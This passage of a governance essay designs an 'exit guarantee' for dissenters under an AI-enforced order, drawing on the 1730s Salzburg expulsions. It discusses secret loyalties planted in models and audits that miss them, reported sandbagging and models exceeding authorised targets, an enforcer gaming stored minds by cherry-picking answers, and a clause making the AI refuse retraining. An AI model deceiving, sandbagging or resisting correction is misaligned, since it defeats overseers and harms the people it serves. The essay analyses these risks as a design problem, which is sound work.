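By the time Plotho left the Gastein valley in 1736, he had sold all but two of the emigrants' farms there that were on Salzburg's list, mostly for not much less than their last recorded price. But other prices had risen. A cow cost 12 gulden in 1730 and 17 in 1735, so 600 gulden from the sale of a farm would have bought 50 cows before the expulsion and only 35 afterwards. The emigrants still did far better than those who left Germany in the 1930s, probably in large part because of Prussian pressure. Salzburg told its officials not to let Plotho collect money for people who had gone to Georgia, since they were not Prussian subjects. It is unknown whether the Georgia emigrants were ever paid.

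### A liberty or a way to remove dissenters

Wilhelm regards the right to emigrate as a rare exception in a society that tied subjects to their lords, and thinks it secured a minimum of freedom of conscience. That view is reasonable because the right belonged to ordinary people, and a prince could not lawfully refuse it to anyone who met the conditions. The Salzburg families who asked to leave before the decree evidently valued this right.

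But rulers also used emigration to choose their subjects. After the Habsburgs defeated a Protestant revolt in Bohemia in 1620, they ordered Protestants there to convert or leave, and historians commonly estimate that more than 100,000 people left. In the 18th century, Wilhelm reports, German governments came to see a large population as a source of wealth and tried to stop people from leaving. In 1767 the emperor banned emigration to foreign countries. Yet governments exempted Jews, unbelievers and beggars from such bans, or quietly let them go.

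Historians have no reliable figure for how many emigrants chose to leave and how many had to, and Salzburg shows why one would be hard to produce. When 237 people left Gastein in June 1732, the judge reported that he had induced them to leave of their own free choice. He was probably following instructions to make the emigration look voluntary. Relying on such reports could therefore overstate how many people left willingly.

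The people who stayed are just as hard to classify. In the autumn of 1732, missionaries in Gastein listed 644 people they suspected of being Lutherans, while only 349 had left. If the suspicions were right, about two-thirds of the valley's Lutherans had pretended to be Catholic. The local priest thought that many did it to keep their farms. Staying did not mean that they consented to Firmian's religious policy.

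Both readings seem right to me, because what mattered was who decided. In June 1731 the peasants asked for permission to leave if they could not worship, and in October Firmian ordered them to leave. The treaty made this easier by putting voluntary and forced emigrants in the same section.

Later expulsions were harsher. From 1733 Salzburg banished people it caught practising Lutheranism and did not let them take their children. In an earlier case, a grandfather had his two-year-old grandson taken from relatives who were emigrating to join the boy's father. The father spent years asking for his son. When the boy was ten, the government told the judge to persuade him to stay and then let him decide, and he stayed.

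### Lessons for an exit guarantee

An exit guarantee should state that nobody may order another person to use it. This would not stop a determined enforcer, so expulsion should also cost more than toleration. If tolerating a dissenter costs the coalition 120 and her exit share costs it 100, the coalition saves 20 by driving her out. If it owed a double share to anyone it expelled, driving her out would cost it 80 more than letting her stay. Some people would then try to get themselves expelled, so an outside tribunal would have to decide who had been forced to leave. It should look at how people lived before they left and give little weight to a signed request to leave.

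Firmian's use of the word "rebel" suggests another rule, that an accusation should never cancel the right to leave or shorten the time allowed. A court can deal with any crime separately.

Besides the 90-day deadline for the enforcer, the guarantee should let leavers take years to depart if they wish. The three-year minimum and the right to appoint a manager were good rules, and the Salzburgers lost money largely because they did not benefit from them. The guarantee should also bar anyone who can veto a buyer from buying the property themselves.

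People also need to know where they would be going before they have to decide whether to leave. In Gastein, more people admitted to being Lutherans and agreed to leave once they had heard about East Prussia. The ten thousand should be able to inspect their island before they give notice, and anyone afraid to reveal an interest in leaving should be able to read about the island without the coalition knowing.

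Much of what protected the Salzburgers would be missing from an AI-enforced order. Frederick William could threaten reprisals against his Catholic subjects because Catholic princes cared about them. He took in the emigrants because he needed farmers, a need that automation would remove. Lutherans in Gastein could hide their faith from missionaries for months or years, which would be much harder under an enforcer that could read everyone's letters and listen in their homes.

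The Empire's division among many rulers helped the Salzburgers most. Its courts and treaties did not keep them in their homes or secure the three years they were due before leaving, and a guarantor of the peace turned their delegates away. They found a new home and recovered part of their property because Prussia wanted them and was strong enough to press Salzburg. If several AI-enforced orders existed side by side, one of them might do the same for people leaving another. Under a single worldwide enforcer, no outside power could do this, so the right to leave would have to be built into the enforcer itself.

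## Building the promise into the AI that enforces it

Louis XIV could revoke his grandfather's edict because his judges and soldiers obeyed him rather than the edict. An AI that ran the courts and the army could in principle obey the guarantee instead, even after the coalition that built the AI came to regret the promise. The ten thousand would then not have to rely on a foreign king to speak up for them.

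*Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on how AI might end wars between rising and declining powers, makes a similar case for states, which have nobody above them to enforce a peace deal. It suggests that an AI in control of weapons could offer strong guarantees that no human institution can, namely that it will follow fixed rules indefinitely.

*Law-Following AI 3* argues that AI systems that simply obey their owners would by default have reasons to break the law, which makes it harder to believe anyone's promises now about how they will act once they have advanced AI.

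In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes a promise very difficult or impossible to break. An exit guarantee built into the enforcing AI would be one example. Patell and Guest think such guarantees would reassure rivals completely if they worked, but that nobody yet knows how to build or verify one.

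### Keeping a rule for a million years

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest argument that machines could keep a rule this long. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental work a person can. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AGI and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its founding aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this is possible, not that it is likely or wise.

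The institution first has to record what its founders want. Any written text leaves gaps, so the institution could also store minds that understand the text, such as AI systems that share the founders' aims or, if the technology ever exists, working simulations of the founders' brains.

Digital storage can make this record almost permanent. Suppose the guarantee sits in 11 vaults, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption in any year. Every year a machine compares the copies and restores any that differ from the majority. The majority can be wrong only if at least six copies are corrupted in the same year, which would happen about once in two billion years. With 21 vaults, at least 11 copies would have to be corrupted in the same year, which would happen about once in 30 million billion years.

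The institution also has to apply old rules to new cases. Americans cannot ask James Madison what he meant by a clause in their constitution, but an AI institution could start a fresh copy of a mind stored at the founding, describe the case and ask what the rule was meant to do. The copy would hold exactly the views that the stored mind held at the founding.

The AI systems that do the daily work would keep learning, so their aims might drift. The institution could test them against the stored originals and reset any that had changed. It would have no human staff to die, retire or mutiny. Copies in many places would survive local disasters, and the institution would use overwhelming force against rebels and rivals.

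All this assumes that builders can give an AI the aims they intend, and that the institution is too strong from the start for anyone to overthrow. The first assumption matters most to leavers, because error correction preserves whatever aims the AI actually has. If training gave the AI a slightly wrong idea of what counts as a fair share, the vaults would preserve that mistake too.

Other things could still break the guarantee. The vaults might not fail independently, since one attacker or software flaw could reach them all. The AI will also help to design its successors. If each generation had a 99.9 per cent chance of passing on the guarantee intact, the guarantee would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand generations, unless something compared each new version with the original. An alien civilisation might also be stronger than the AI.

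The same methods could preserve a rule that nobody may ever leave. They help keep a promise once somebody has chosen to make it binding, so people who want to leave still depend on what the founders choose and on whether anyone can check that choice.

### What others would have to check

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes that the major powers first agree on a text and then open the training process to one another. Neyman would accept less than perfect transparency, and thinks it reasonable to hope for something about half as good, in which the powers mostly trust the process. Great powers could accept that because they have other ways to protect themselves, but the ten thousand would depend on it entirely.

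The parties can easily check the text by each keeping a copy and comparing cryptographic fingerprints, which are short codes that change if anyone alters even one character.

It is much harder to show that the AI learned that text and still follows it. The parties would have to watch the training or do it together. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. So the parties would have to keep checking that the AI in charge is the one they approved. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that rivals could hold the weights in joint custody, but warns that inspecting them does not by itself reveal how a model will behave.

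The AI might also have a secret loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines this as an undisclosed tendency, deliberately given to a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. An enforcer with such a loyalty might honour the guarantee for years, then start losing applications to leave when the coalition's leader wanted it to. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can already train simple versions into publicly available models. It also mentions a commercial model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expects several states to have covert insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI automates AI research.

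*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested whether audits could detect secret loyalties planted in AI models. Audits that could only query the models mostly missed the loyalties, even when the auditors knew whom the model served. Checks of the training data did better, so a right to inspect that data may be more useful to the parties than a right to question the finished system.

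Finally, the AI must control enough force to make the coalition keep its promise, and the coalition must not have a second army in reserve. Patell and Guest note that ruling out a secret AI system might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Even that would not be enough, because a faithful AI might invent something for a peaceful purpose that the coalition could later use as a weapon without the AI's help.

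Part of the guarantee could be built into weapons. Governments already put electronic locks on nuclear weapons so that nobody can fire them without authorisation, though these locks restrain individuals, not the government. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, but both sides would have reasons to deceive the sensors. A weapon that shuts down inside a forbidden zone is simpler because it only has to detect its location. This suits an island well, because the coalition's drones could shut down at a boundary at sea. Most of the arsenal would need the device, and somebody would have to check that the coalition was not building drones without it.

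The ten thousand could do hardly any of this checking themselves, so they would depend on powers with their own laboratories. Those powers will check most carefully the clauses that protect their own interests. The exit guarantee is therefore safest if it is written into the same text, and enforced by the same AI, as the peace between those powers, because tampering with one would then put the other in doubt. Even then, *Freeing Thucydides* warns that if AI systems are personally loyal to political leaders, the leaders of the major powers could take everything from everyone else and make that permanent.

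### How reliably current models follow instructions

The laboratories' reports from 2026 show large improvements and some serious gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models facing hard or impossible tasks go beyond their authorised targets. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to its constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave. But in its later report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI also conceded that if GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it", as Transformer reports.

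Even if a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in a million cases would take about three million tests without a failure. Those tests would also have to resemble a situation that has never arisen, in which the AI is stronger than everyone who might correct it.

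### One enforcer or several

A drafter can choose among several architectures, each of which prevents one failure and introduces another.

| Architecture | Failure it prevents | Failure it introduces |
|---|---|---|
| One enforcer | Armed systems fight over who decides | One flaw or secret loyalty affects everything |
| Several enforcers of different designs | One flaw decides the outcome | Deadlock when they disagree |
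| Rival enforcers watching each other | One side quietly breaks its promise | Open conflict, or a pact against leavers |
| A trust that releases the share automatically | The coalition simply does not pay | Theft from the trust, or payment to false claimants |

When several AI systems enforce the promise, much depends on the voting rule. Suppose three systems each have an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a valid claim to an exit share. One system alone would reject about a hundred of ten thousand valid claims. If two of the three had to agree to reject a claim, they would reject about three.

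Using force against leavers should be harder, so the guarantee might require all three AI systems to agree. If each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving an attack, all three would do so only once in a million cases. But if each also has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, they would fail to act in about 3 per cent of real emergencies, such as an engineered virus on the island. The systems must also be independent. Three models trained on the same data by the same company might share a secret loyalty, whereas loyalties planted at different companies would probably be to different people or groups.

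Neyman also considers dividing the work among three systems. One would decide what to do, another would check that the decision was within the rules, and the third would carry it out. This would make it harder for any of them to exceed its powers, but if any one of them stopped working, nobody could leave.

Rival enforcers have the strongest motive to catch each other cheating. In another of Neyman's variations, a Chinese night watchman oversees the United States and its allies while an American one oversees everyone else. He leaves open what happens if the American system tries to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese system tries to block that intervention. Leavers also face the risk that the two powers will agree to ignore each other's treatment of dissenters. A single worldwide order would have no rival enforcers unless its founders deliberately kept two systems separate.

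If a trust holds the share, the coalition can no longer break its promise just by doing nothing. It has to take the share by force or fraud.

The UN Security Council used a similar default in 2015 for its agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Any participant could complain of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over the objections of Russia and China. An exit trust could likewise release a share 30 days after an independent office certified that someone had left, unless a tribunal voted to stop it, so a delay in the vote would help the leavers.

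Patell and Guest examine escrow, in which a third party holds assets that a country forfeits if it breaks its word. They find three difficulties that also affect a trust. One is deciding when to return the assets, since the country could wait until it has them back and then attack. They suggest using assets the country can leave in escrow indefinitely, such as computer chips kept abroad that it can still use remotely. An exit trust could similarly rent its power stations and chips to the coalition until leavers claimed them.

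A fixed sum would soon be trivial, so the trust could instead receive a fixed fraction of whatever the coalition builds.

The remaining difficulty is theft. The holder could destroy the assets as soon as an attack began, so the attacker would have to strike in two places at once. Destroying the assets makes sense for a deposit that the coalition would forfeit, but less sense for the exit share, because the ten thousand would lose their power station too.

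A trust run by three differently built systems, with a two-thirds vote required to pay, looks like the best combination. It would still need a way to verify who had left. The coalition could invent leavers to drain the trust, or persuade the office that verifies departures that real leavers had changed their minds. That office therefore needs as much protection as the trust's vaults.

### Who may change the guarantee

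The coalition could repeal any guarantee it can amend, but making the guarantee unamendable would make its mistakes permanent. Forethought sees the same problem in the code for its nightwatchmen. A code that is too broad and too hard to update might prevent moral progress, but if it were too easy to update, rogue actors could alter it.

One protection is to give leavers a veto over changes to the promise. Suppose the coalition expects another 100,000 people to leave in the coming decades, each with a share of 100. Halving the share would save it 5 million. If only the 10,000 people who have already left hold the veto, the coalition could offer each of them 200 to agree, at a cost of 2 million. They would lose nothing by agreeing, because they have already received their own shares. The veto should therefore also belong to people who have not left, perhaps through a panel drawn by lot, whose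 members would not know whether they or their children might one day want to go. But a veto can also preserve mistakes, because people who profit from a mistake will refuse to correct it.

A delay lets people leave before a bad amendment takes effect. If the delay is 25 years, a child born on the day of the vote will turn sixteen with nine years left to leave on the old terms. Anyone born more than nine years after the vote will turn sixteen after the amendment has taken effect. The delay could also make repeal expensive. If one person in a thousand left early to avoid losing half a share, 8.2 million people would go, and the coalition would owe them 820 million to save 5 million. But a delay also keeps mistakes in force, and it protects people only if they can still leave in the meantime.

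An expiry date means the parties must revisit the guarantee. Forethought cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Intelsat's members still needed one another when they renegotiated, but leavers might have nothing to offer. A scheduled review would therefore suit leavers better than an expiry date, with the old terms continuing if the parties failed to agree.

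Forethought suggests that such deadlines could be measured by the amount of computing done since the law began, rather than by calendar time. That might suit a review in a world changing very fast, but not a delay meant to let children grow up.

A workable amendment rule could combine these devices:

1. The coalition may give leavers more by an ordinary vote, with immediate effect.
2. It may change the form of the share but not its value if a panel of residents and the departed communities both agree. The change takes effect after 90 days.
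3. It may give leavers less only with the same two consents and after a delay of 25 years. The cut never applies to people who have already left.
4. The AI refuses any retraining that would change its treatment of leavers unless the coalition has followed these steps.

Suppose the guarantee promises every community a certain kind of reactor, and thirty years later physicists discover that it can be used to make weapons. The coalition offers solar plants of equal value, both groups agree, and the change takes effect in 90 days. If the coalition tries to halve the share, it has to win both votes and then wait 25 years, so everyone alive on the day of the vote has time to leave first. The coalition would have to wait just as long to correct a share that was too generous. A share set as a fraction of the whole is less likely to become too generous, because it shrinks if the economy does.

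The rule should not name the governments that may vote. Neyman compares naming the United States and China in such a document to living today under an old treaty that gave the Vatican great power.

The last clause is the most dangerous, because people often need to retrain an AI to correct its faults. Patell and Guest warn that building systems to preserve a commitment through every later generation could mean suppressing this ability. One way to reduce the danger is to give several parties the power to switch the AI off individually, but allow changes to its aims only through the full amendment process. The coalition might then switch it off just to stop people leaving. To prevent this, the weapons around the island could lock whenever the AI was off, and a simpler system could go on releasing exit shares. A real attacker on the island would then have a strong reason to get the AI switched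 off, so the simpler system should release nothing that could cause a catastrophe.

### Keeping the words and changing the meaning

An enforcer that cannot change a rule's text may still reinterpret it. The War Powers Resolution requires American presidents to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorises them. As Patell and Guest recount, the government argued in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", so the limit did not apply. Presidents must also tell Congress in a "timely fashion" about any covert operation they did not report in advance, and the two branches have disagreed about what "timely" means. President Reagan did not tell Congress about secret arms sales to Iran for about ten months.

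The coalition's AI could treat "leave" in the same way. It might rule that a family had left after moving to a district with a new name but the same AI tutors. If the technology existed, it might keep a woman in the valley, send a digital copy of her to the island, and count that as leaving. "Share" is just as easy to misinterpret. An equal share of all *available* resources would be nothing if the coalition first reserved everything for itself. Or the coalition might give the ten thousand every watt they were due as credit that they could spend only in its shops.

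The drafter can make this harder by defining the words by their results. A person has left when none of the coalition's rules apply to her except the standing conditions, and when she may stay away for life. She has received her share when she can use it without the coalition's permission. The renamed district, the digital copy and the shop credit all fail these tests. The text could also include a thousand decided examples that the parties agree on before anyone knows which reading would favour them.

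New cases will still come up, and the stored minds from *AGI and Lock-in* could help with those. But whoever words the question can influence the answer. An enforcer could word a case a thousand different ways, put each version to a fresh copy, and report only the reply it liked. Leavers should be able to put the case to a copy in their own words, and the enforcer should have to publish every question and answer. If the copies disagreed, the leavers' reading would win. Courts in many countries similarly interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it.

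A mind that never changes will also keep the prejudices of its time. If the founders believed that no computer program could be a person, the copies they stored would still hold that view in a million years, and digital minds could not use the guarantee without an amendment. If whoever makes digital minds has to provide those minds' shares, including them would take nothing from other leavers, so the coalition could do it immediately, though the rule would not require it to.

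## Whether leavers can supply and defend themselves

If the AI that enforces the guarantee turns out to have a flaw or a secret loyalty, the ten thousand would have to rely on what they have on the island. They would need to live without the coalition's supplies and defend themselves well enough that an attacker would lose more than it gained.

### Living without the enforcer

When Singapore separated from Malaysia in 1965, much of its water was piped from the Malaysian state of Johor. The separation agreement guaranteed the supply, but Malaysia's prime minister told a British diplomat that he could always threaten to turn off the water if Singapore's foreign policy harmed Malaysia. He never did, and Singapore has since spent decades building reservoirs and plants to desalinate and recycle water.

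The ten thousand would depend on more than water.

| Need | How the enforcer could cut it off | What the leavers would need instead |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Stop deliveries of fuel | Their own power plant, with years of fuel or none to buy |
| Materials | Block shipments of metals and fertiliser | Mines, recycling and stockpiles |
| Chips | Refuse to sell replacements | A chip factory, or a large store of spares |
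| AI systems | Withhold updates or switch them off remotely | The model weights, and computers that can run them offline |
| Repair | Withhold spare parts | Machines that can make parts, including their own |

Chips are probably the hardest of these. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it relies on thousands of suppliers. A community could store spare chips instead of making them. If it runs 1,000 chips and a tenth fail each year, 2,000 spares will last twenty years. In that time it might learn to make older, simpler types of chips, which would run its pumps and clinics but not the best AI.

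One missing item can undo the guarantee. Suppose the island makes 99 per cent of what it uses and imports only the seals for the pumps that cool its power plant. The coalition stops selling seals. Within months the pumps fail, and the waterworks and greenhouses lose power. The coalition then offers new seals to any community that accepts AI tutors. It has not touched the island or the exit share, so it can say it has kept its promise.

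For each item, the leavers should compare how long their stock will last with how long they would need to learn to make a substitute. If they have seals for one year and would need three years to learn to make them, the coalition could dictate terms for the two years in between. Good AI would shorten the learning, since ten thousand people cannot include an expert in everything, but the coalition would have to be unable to switch it off or secretly influence it.

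Dependence on imports can also make a community look dangerous. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of Britain, an island that was fairly safe from invasion but came to need food and materials from abroad. It therefore needed a navy strong enough to prevent a blockade, which could also threaten every other country's trade. An island that could feed itself and make its own repairs would need fewer ships, and its neighbours would have less to fear from it.

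### Why small states manage today

Small states often do well. *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2004) reports that the number of independent countries rose from 76 in 1946 to 193 in 2002. Income per head grew faster in Singapore, with three million people, than in any other country between 1960 and 1990.

They explain this largely by trade. In their model, a country with a share *S* of the world economy has an effective market of *S* + (1 − *S*)*ω*, where *ω* runs from 0 when borders are closed to 1 when trade is completely free. If *ω* falls from 1 to 0.5, a country with half the world economy loses a quarter of its market, while the ten thousand lose almost exactly half of theirs. If it falls to 0, the large country still has a market of half the world economy, while the ten thousand can trade only with one another. Where the coalition is the only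 trading partner, it decides the value of *ω*.

Defence also costs more per person for small groups. A $100 million radar system costs $1 each for a hundred million people and $10,000 each for ten thousand. In *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?*, a 2015 article in E-International Relations, Alesina and Spolaore credit NATO with cutting the cost of self-defence in Europe, but warn that such alliances may not stay effective. Alesina and colleagues also point out that a protector may want something in return. In an earlier paper, *International Conflict, Defense Spending, and the Size of Countries*, Alesina and Spolaore predict that countries will break up more often when conflict becomes less likely.

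The success of small states shows that people can live well in small groups when stronger powers trade with them and leave them in peace, but the ten thousand have to plan for a stronger power that does neither.

### The offense-defense balance

Whether a small community can hold out depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. Jervis says the offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. When the defense has a large enough advantage, weak states can hold off strong ones or make conquest not worth trying. He thought a world of self-sufficient islands would be fairly safe, because a small army and some shore defenses could repel an invasion. Only very weak states would be vulnerable, but the ten thousand would be among them.

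The balance between attack and defense can change as both sides spend more, even if the ratio of their spending stays the same. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows this with a model of software flaws, in which an attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not found and fixed. Suppose the island's software has 100 flaws, each side finds flaws at random, and the coalition always makes ten times as much effort as the island.

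| Coalition's effort | Leavers' effort | Flaws only the coalition knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 500 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

When both sides put in more effort, the coalition benefits at first because it finds flaws that the leavers miss. Once it has found all 100, more effort gains it nothing, while the leavers keep catching up. The model leaves out any flaws added in the meantime, which is optimistic for software in use. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which would favour the leavers.

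Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions. Suppose the island has ten landing places, each with room for one unit of attacking troops, and attackers need twice the defenders' strength to break through. If the leavers have 1 unit and the coalition has 10, the leavers can put only 0.1 at each place. The coalition lands one unit at each, loses 0.2 of it, and gets 8 units ashore in total. If the leavers have 5 units and the coalition has 50, the leavers can put 0.5 at each place. The coalition can still land only one unit at each, so none of its troops break through. But the model covers a single assault, and the coalition would send its other 40 units next.

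Recent work does not settle whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a tool for finding software flaws serves both. It also cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology, and says AI may increase it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that high spending helps defenders only if they actually spend the money, which ten thousand leavers may struggle to do while also building houses and a hospital. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, including how likely attacks are, how much damage they do and how easily one side can coerce the other. The leavers should care most about coercion, since the coalition could get its way by shutting down their power plant once and threatening to do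 it again.

### A tenth of the force

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled combat in which every unit can fire at every enemy unit. Under his square law, a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger side fires more shots and also has more units for the enemy to destroy.

Suppose the coalition sends 1,000 armed drones against the leavers' 100. If the drones are equally good, the coalition's strength is 1,000², or 1,000,000, and the leavers' is 100², or 10,000. The coalition would destroy all 100 drones and lose only about five. For an even fight, the leavers' drones would have to be 100 times as effective as the coalition's.

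Distance can reduce the advantage the leavers' drones need if it prevents the coalition from attacking with all its drones at once. Jervis makes this point about seas and mountains, which attackers can cross only a few at a time. If the drones arrive in ten groups of 100, each group has a strength of 10,000 and together they have 100,000, so the leavers' drones need to be only ten times as effective, rather than 100.

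Fortification helps too. Armies have long used a rule of thumb that attackers need three times the defenders' numbers at the point where they try to break through. Under the square law, if fortification offsets that ratio, it multiplies each defender's effectiveness by 3², or 9.

The leavers also don't have to win. If the island is worth as much to the coalition as 60 drones, the leavers only have to be able to destroy more than 60 before they lose. A coalition that starts with 1,000 drones and ends with 940 has lost 1,000² − 940² = 116,400 in strength. The leavers can inflict that loss with 100 drones that are each about 12 times as effective as one of the coalition's. The table shows how effective each of their drones must be compared with one of the coalition's.

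| The leavers' aim | All 1,000 attack at once | Ten groups of 100 | Ten groups, against fortifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even fight | 100 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Destroying 60 before they lose | 12 | 0.84 | 0.09 |

These figures are encouraging, but they depend on the cost of a drone. If automated factories cut the coalition's costs by nine-tenths, the island would be worth 600 drones. Against an attack by all 1,000 at once, the leavers' drones would then have to be 84 times as effective instead of 12, unless cheaper production let the leavers build more of their own. Rulers also have to answer for the people a human army loses, while an automated army loses only machines. The square law has fitted real battles unevenly, so it is better for seeing which factors matter than for predicting who would win.

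The leavers could also make the island worth less to anyone who takes it by force. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) includes a model in which an attack damages the territory it is meant to seize. Suppose the island is worth 60 and taking it requires 20 units of effort, each of which subtracts 1 from the coalition's gain, so the coalition gains 40. If each unit of effort also destroys 2 of the island's value, the island is worth only 20 when the coalition takes it, and the coalition gains nothing.

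In the Second World War, Switzerland tried to deter an invasion partly by preparing to blow up the Alpine railway tunnels that Germany and Italy used. Historians disagree about how much this helped, since Germany also had other reasons not to invade. The ten thousand leavers could likewise prepare to wreck their own power plant. That might deter a coalition that wanted the plant, but not one that wanted to impose AI tutors on them.

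### Whether space favours defenders

An orbital habitat might be easier to defend than an island. In a talk from June 2026, Rob Wiblin describes an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge about war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy. The attacker's best weapon is a laser powered by a great many stars, which could destroy the Earth within a few thousandths of a second, without warning. But an attacker 2.5 million light years away has to aim with information that will be five million years out of date when the beam arrives. It can hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but not habitats that keep changing course at random.

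Missiles can correct their aim as they approach, but they travel more slowly than light. A missile launched from the next galaxy at nine-tenths of the speed of light would give defenders who saw the launch more than 250,000 years' warning. A slight push would make it miss, so they would not need to destroy it. An invasion fleet would have to slow down before it arrived, and its engines would be visible for thousands of years. Wiblin concludes that a well-prepared civilisation would be very hard to dislodge and that attacking it would rarely be worthwhile.

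Distance would help the ten thousand much less. A 1975 NASA study designed a habitat for ten thousand people that was about 1.8 kilometres across. Suppose its engines can accelerate it at a hundred-thousandth of Earth's gravity. Near the Moon, light from the habitat can reach Earth and a laser beam can return in under three seconds, and in that time the habitat can shift by less than a millimetre. Near Saturn, the round trip takes more than two and a half hours, and the habitat can be four kilometres from its expected position. A habitat near Saturn could therefore dodge a narrow beam from Earth, but not a self-steering missile or a laser that the coalition had stationed nearby.

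Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that attackers already have the advantage in today's military use of space, because they are getting better at tracking objects and moving between orbits. This is compatible with Millidge's argument, since Goodman is writing about satellites close to the Earth and to one another. However, Millidge assumes two sides of roughly equal strength. If the coalition had a hundred thousand times the leavers' resources, even a very large advantage for defenders might not save the leavers. Leavers who hid and kept moving would also collect sunlight less efficiently, because the most efficient collectors are huge structures that cannot dodge.

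Some weapons could make these calculations pointless. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) lists several that might destroy far more than their target. Besides vacuum decay, they include machines that copy themselves from star to star, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Stone expects destructive technology to eventually outpace every defence, as nuclear weapons already have. One reader replied that superintelligent AI would control any civilisation before it reached the stars, so nobody in it could build such weapons. But leavers would then depend on the enforcer's AI again.

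Jervis observes that nuclear weapons protect states about as well as a strong defence would, because any attacker would be destroyed in return. A community that could set off vacuum decay would have the same protection without an army, so the most effective deterrent for a very weak group may be one that nobody else could allow it to have.

### Whether to arm the leavers

Stronger defenses make the leavers' exit safer, but they make it harder for anyone to rescue minds that suffer on the island or to close a laboratory that is about to release a virus.

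Dickens comes closest to wanting everyone armed. His plan would give each person their own AI, though he would prefer a treaty that stops the development of dangerous AI. He doubts the plan would help if attacking turned out to be easier than defending, because a few malicious people could then use their AIs to do catastrophic damage. Forethought would instead put a nightwatchman in every colony and ensure that the colonists could never overpower it.

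The strongest argument for arming leavers is that the enforcer may break its word, as rulers often have. The strongest argument against it is that, with enough communities, one will eventually turn to torture or build a weapon that spreads, and keeping leavers weak protects everyone from that. Until someone can build a nightwatchman that is sure to enforce only its narrow code, disarmed leavers can rely only on the enforcer's good behaviour.

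Moderate defences might deter theft without preventing rescue. Suppose the island is worth 60 to a coalition that wants to rob it, while the coalition and its neighbours would accept losses of 500 to free a million tortured minds. Defences that could inflict losses of 100 would deter the robbery but not the rescue. They would not deter the coalition if it hated the islanders' religion enough to accept losses of 500 to attack them for it. Wiblin makes a similar exception for attackers who want to destroy another civilisation for its own sake. The defences would also prevent rescue if nobody cared enough about digital minds to accept losses of 100 to free them.

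Giving hopelessly weak leavers somewhat better defences could also make a war bloodier without preventing it. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defenders have a large advantage and worst when attackers have a moderate one, because both sides then spend heavily on arms and any wars are large. When attackers have a large advantage, war is more likely but smaller and shorter. Somewhat better defences could move leavers from this last case to the moderate one.

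The kind of weapon matters as well as the amount. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Jervis quotes a Japanese diplomat who described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". A guarantee could allow leavers sea mines, shelters and short-range interceptors, but ban missiles that could reach the mainland and weapons that spread by themselves. This would give the coalition less reason to fear the leavers, though it would not prevent cruelty on the island. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* warns that no weapon is inherently offensive or defensive, and that even missile defences can be destabilising. A state that can shoot down its enemy's missiles may feel free to strike first. This is less of a worry with an island of ten thousand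 people, who could not win a war they started.

The Pacific agreement lasted until Japan withdrew in the 1930s, and each side had a large navy throughout. The leavers would start with no defences. If the coalition knew that their defences would make an attack not worthwhile in five years, it would have a reason to attack before then. Machines should therefore build and test the defences before anyone moves to the island. The leavers should also buy the parts from more than one supplier and have their own AI search them for flaws, because if the coalition had made every interceptor, it would know how to switch them off.
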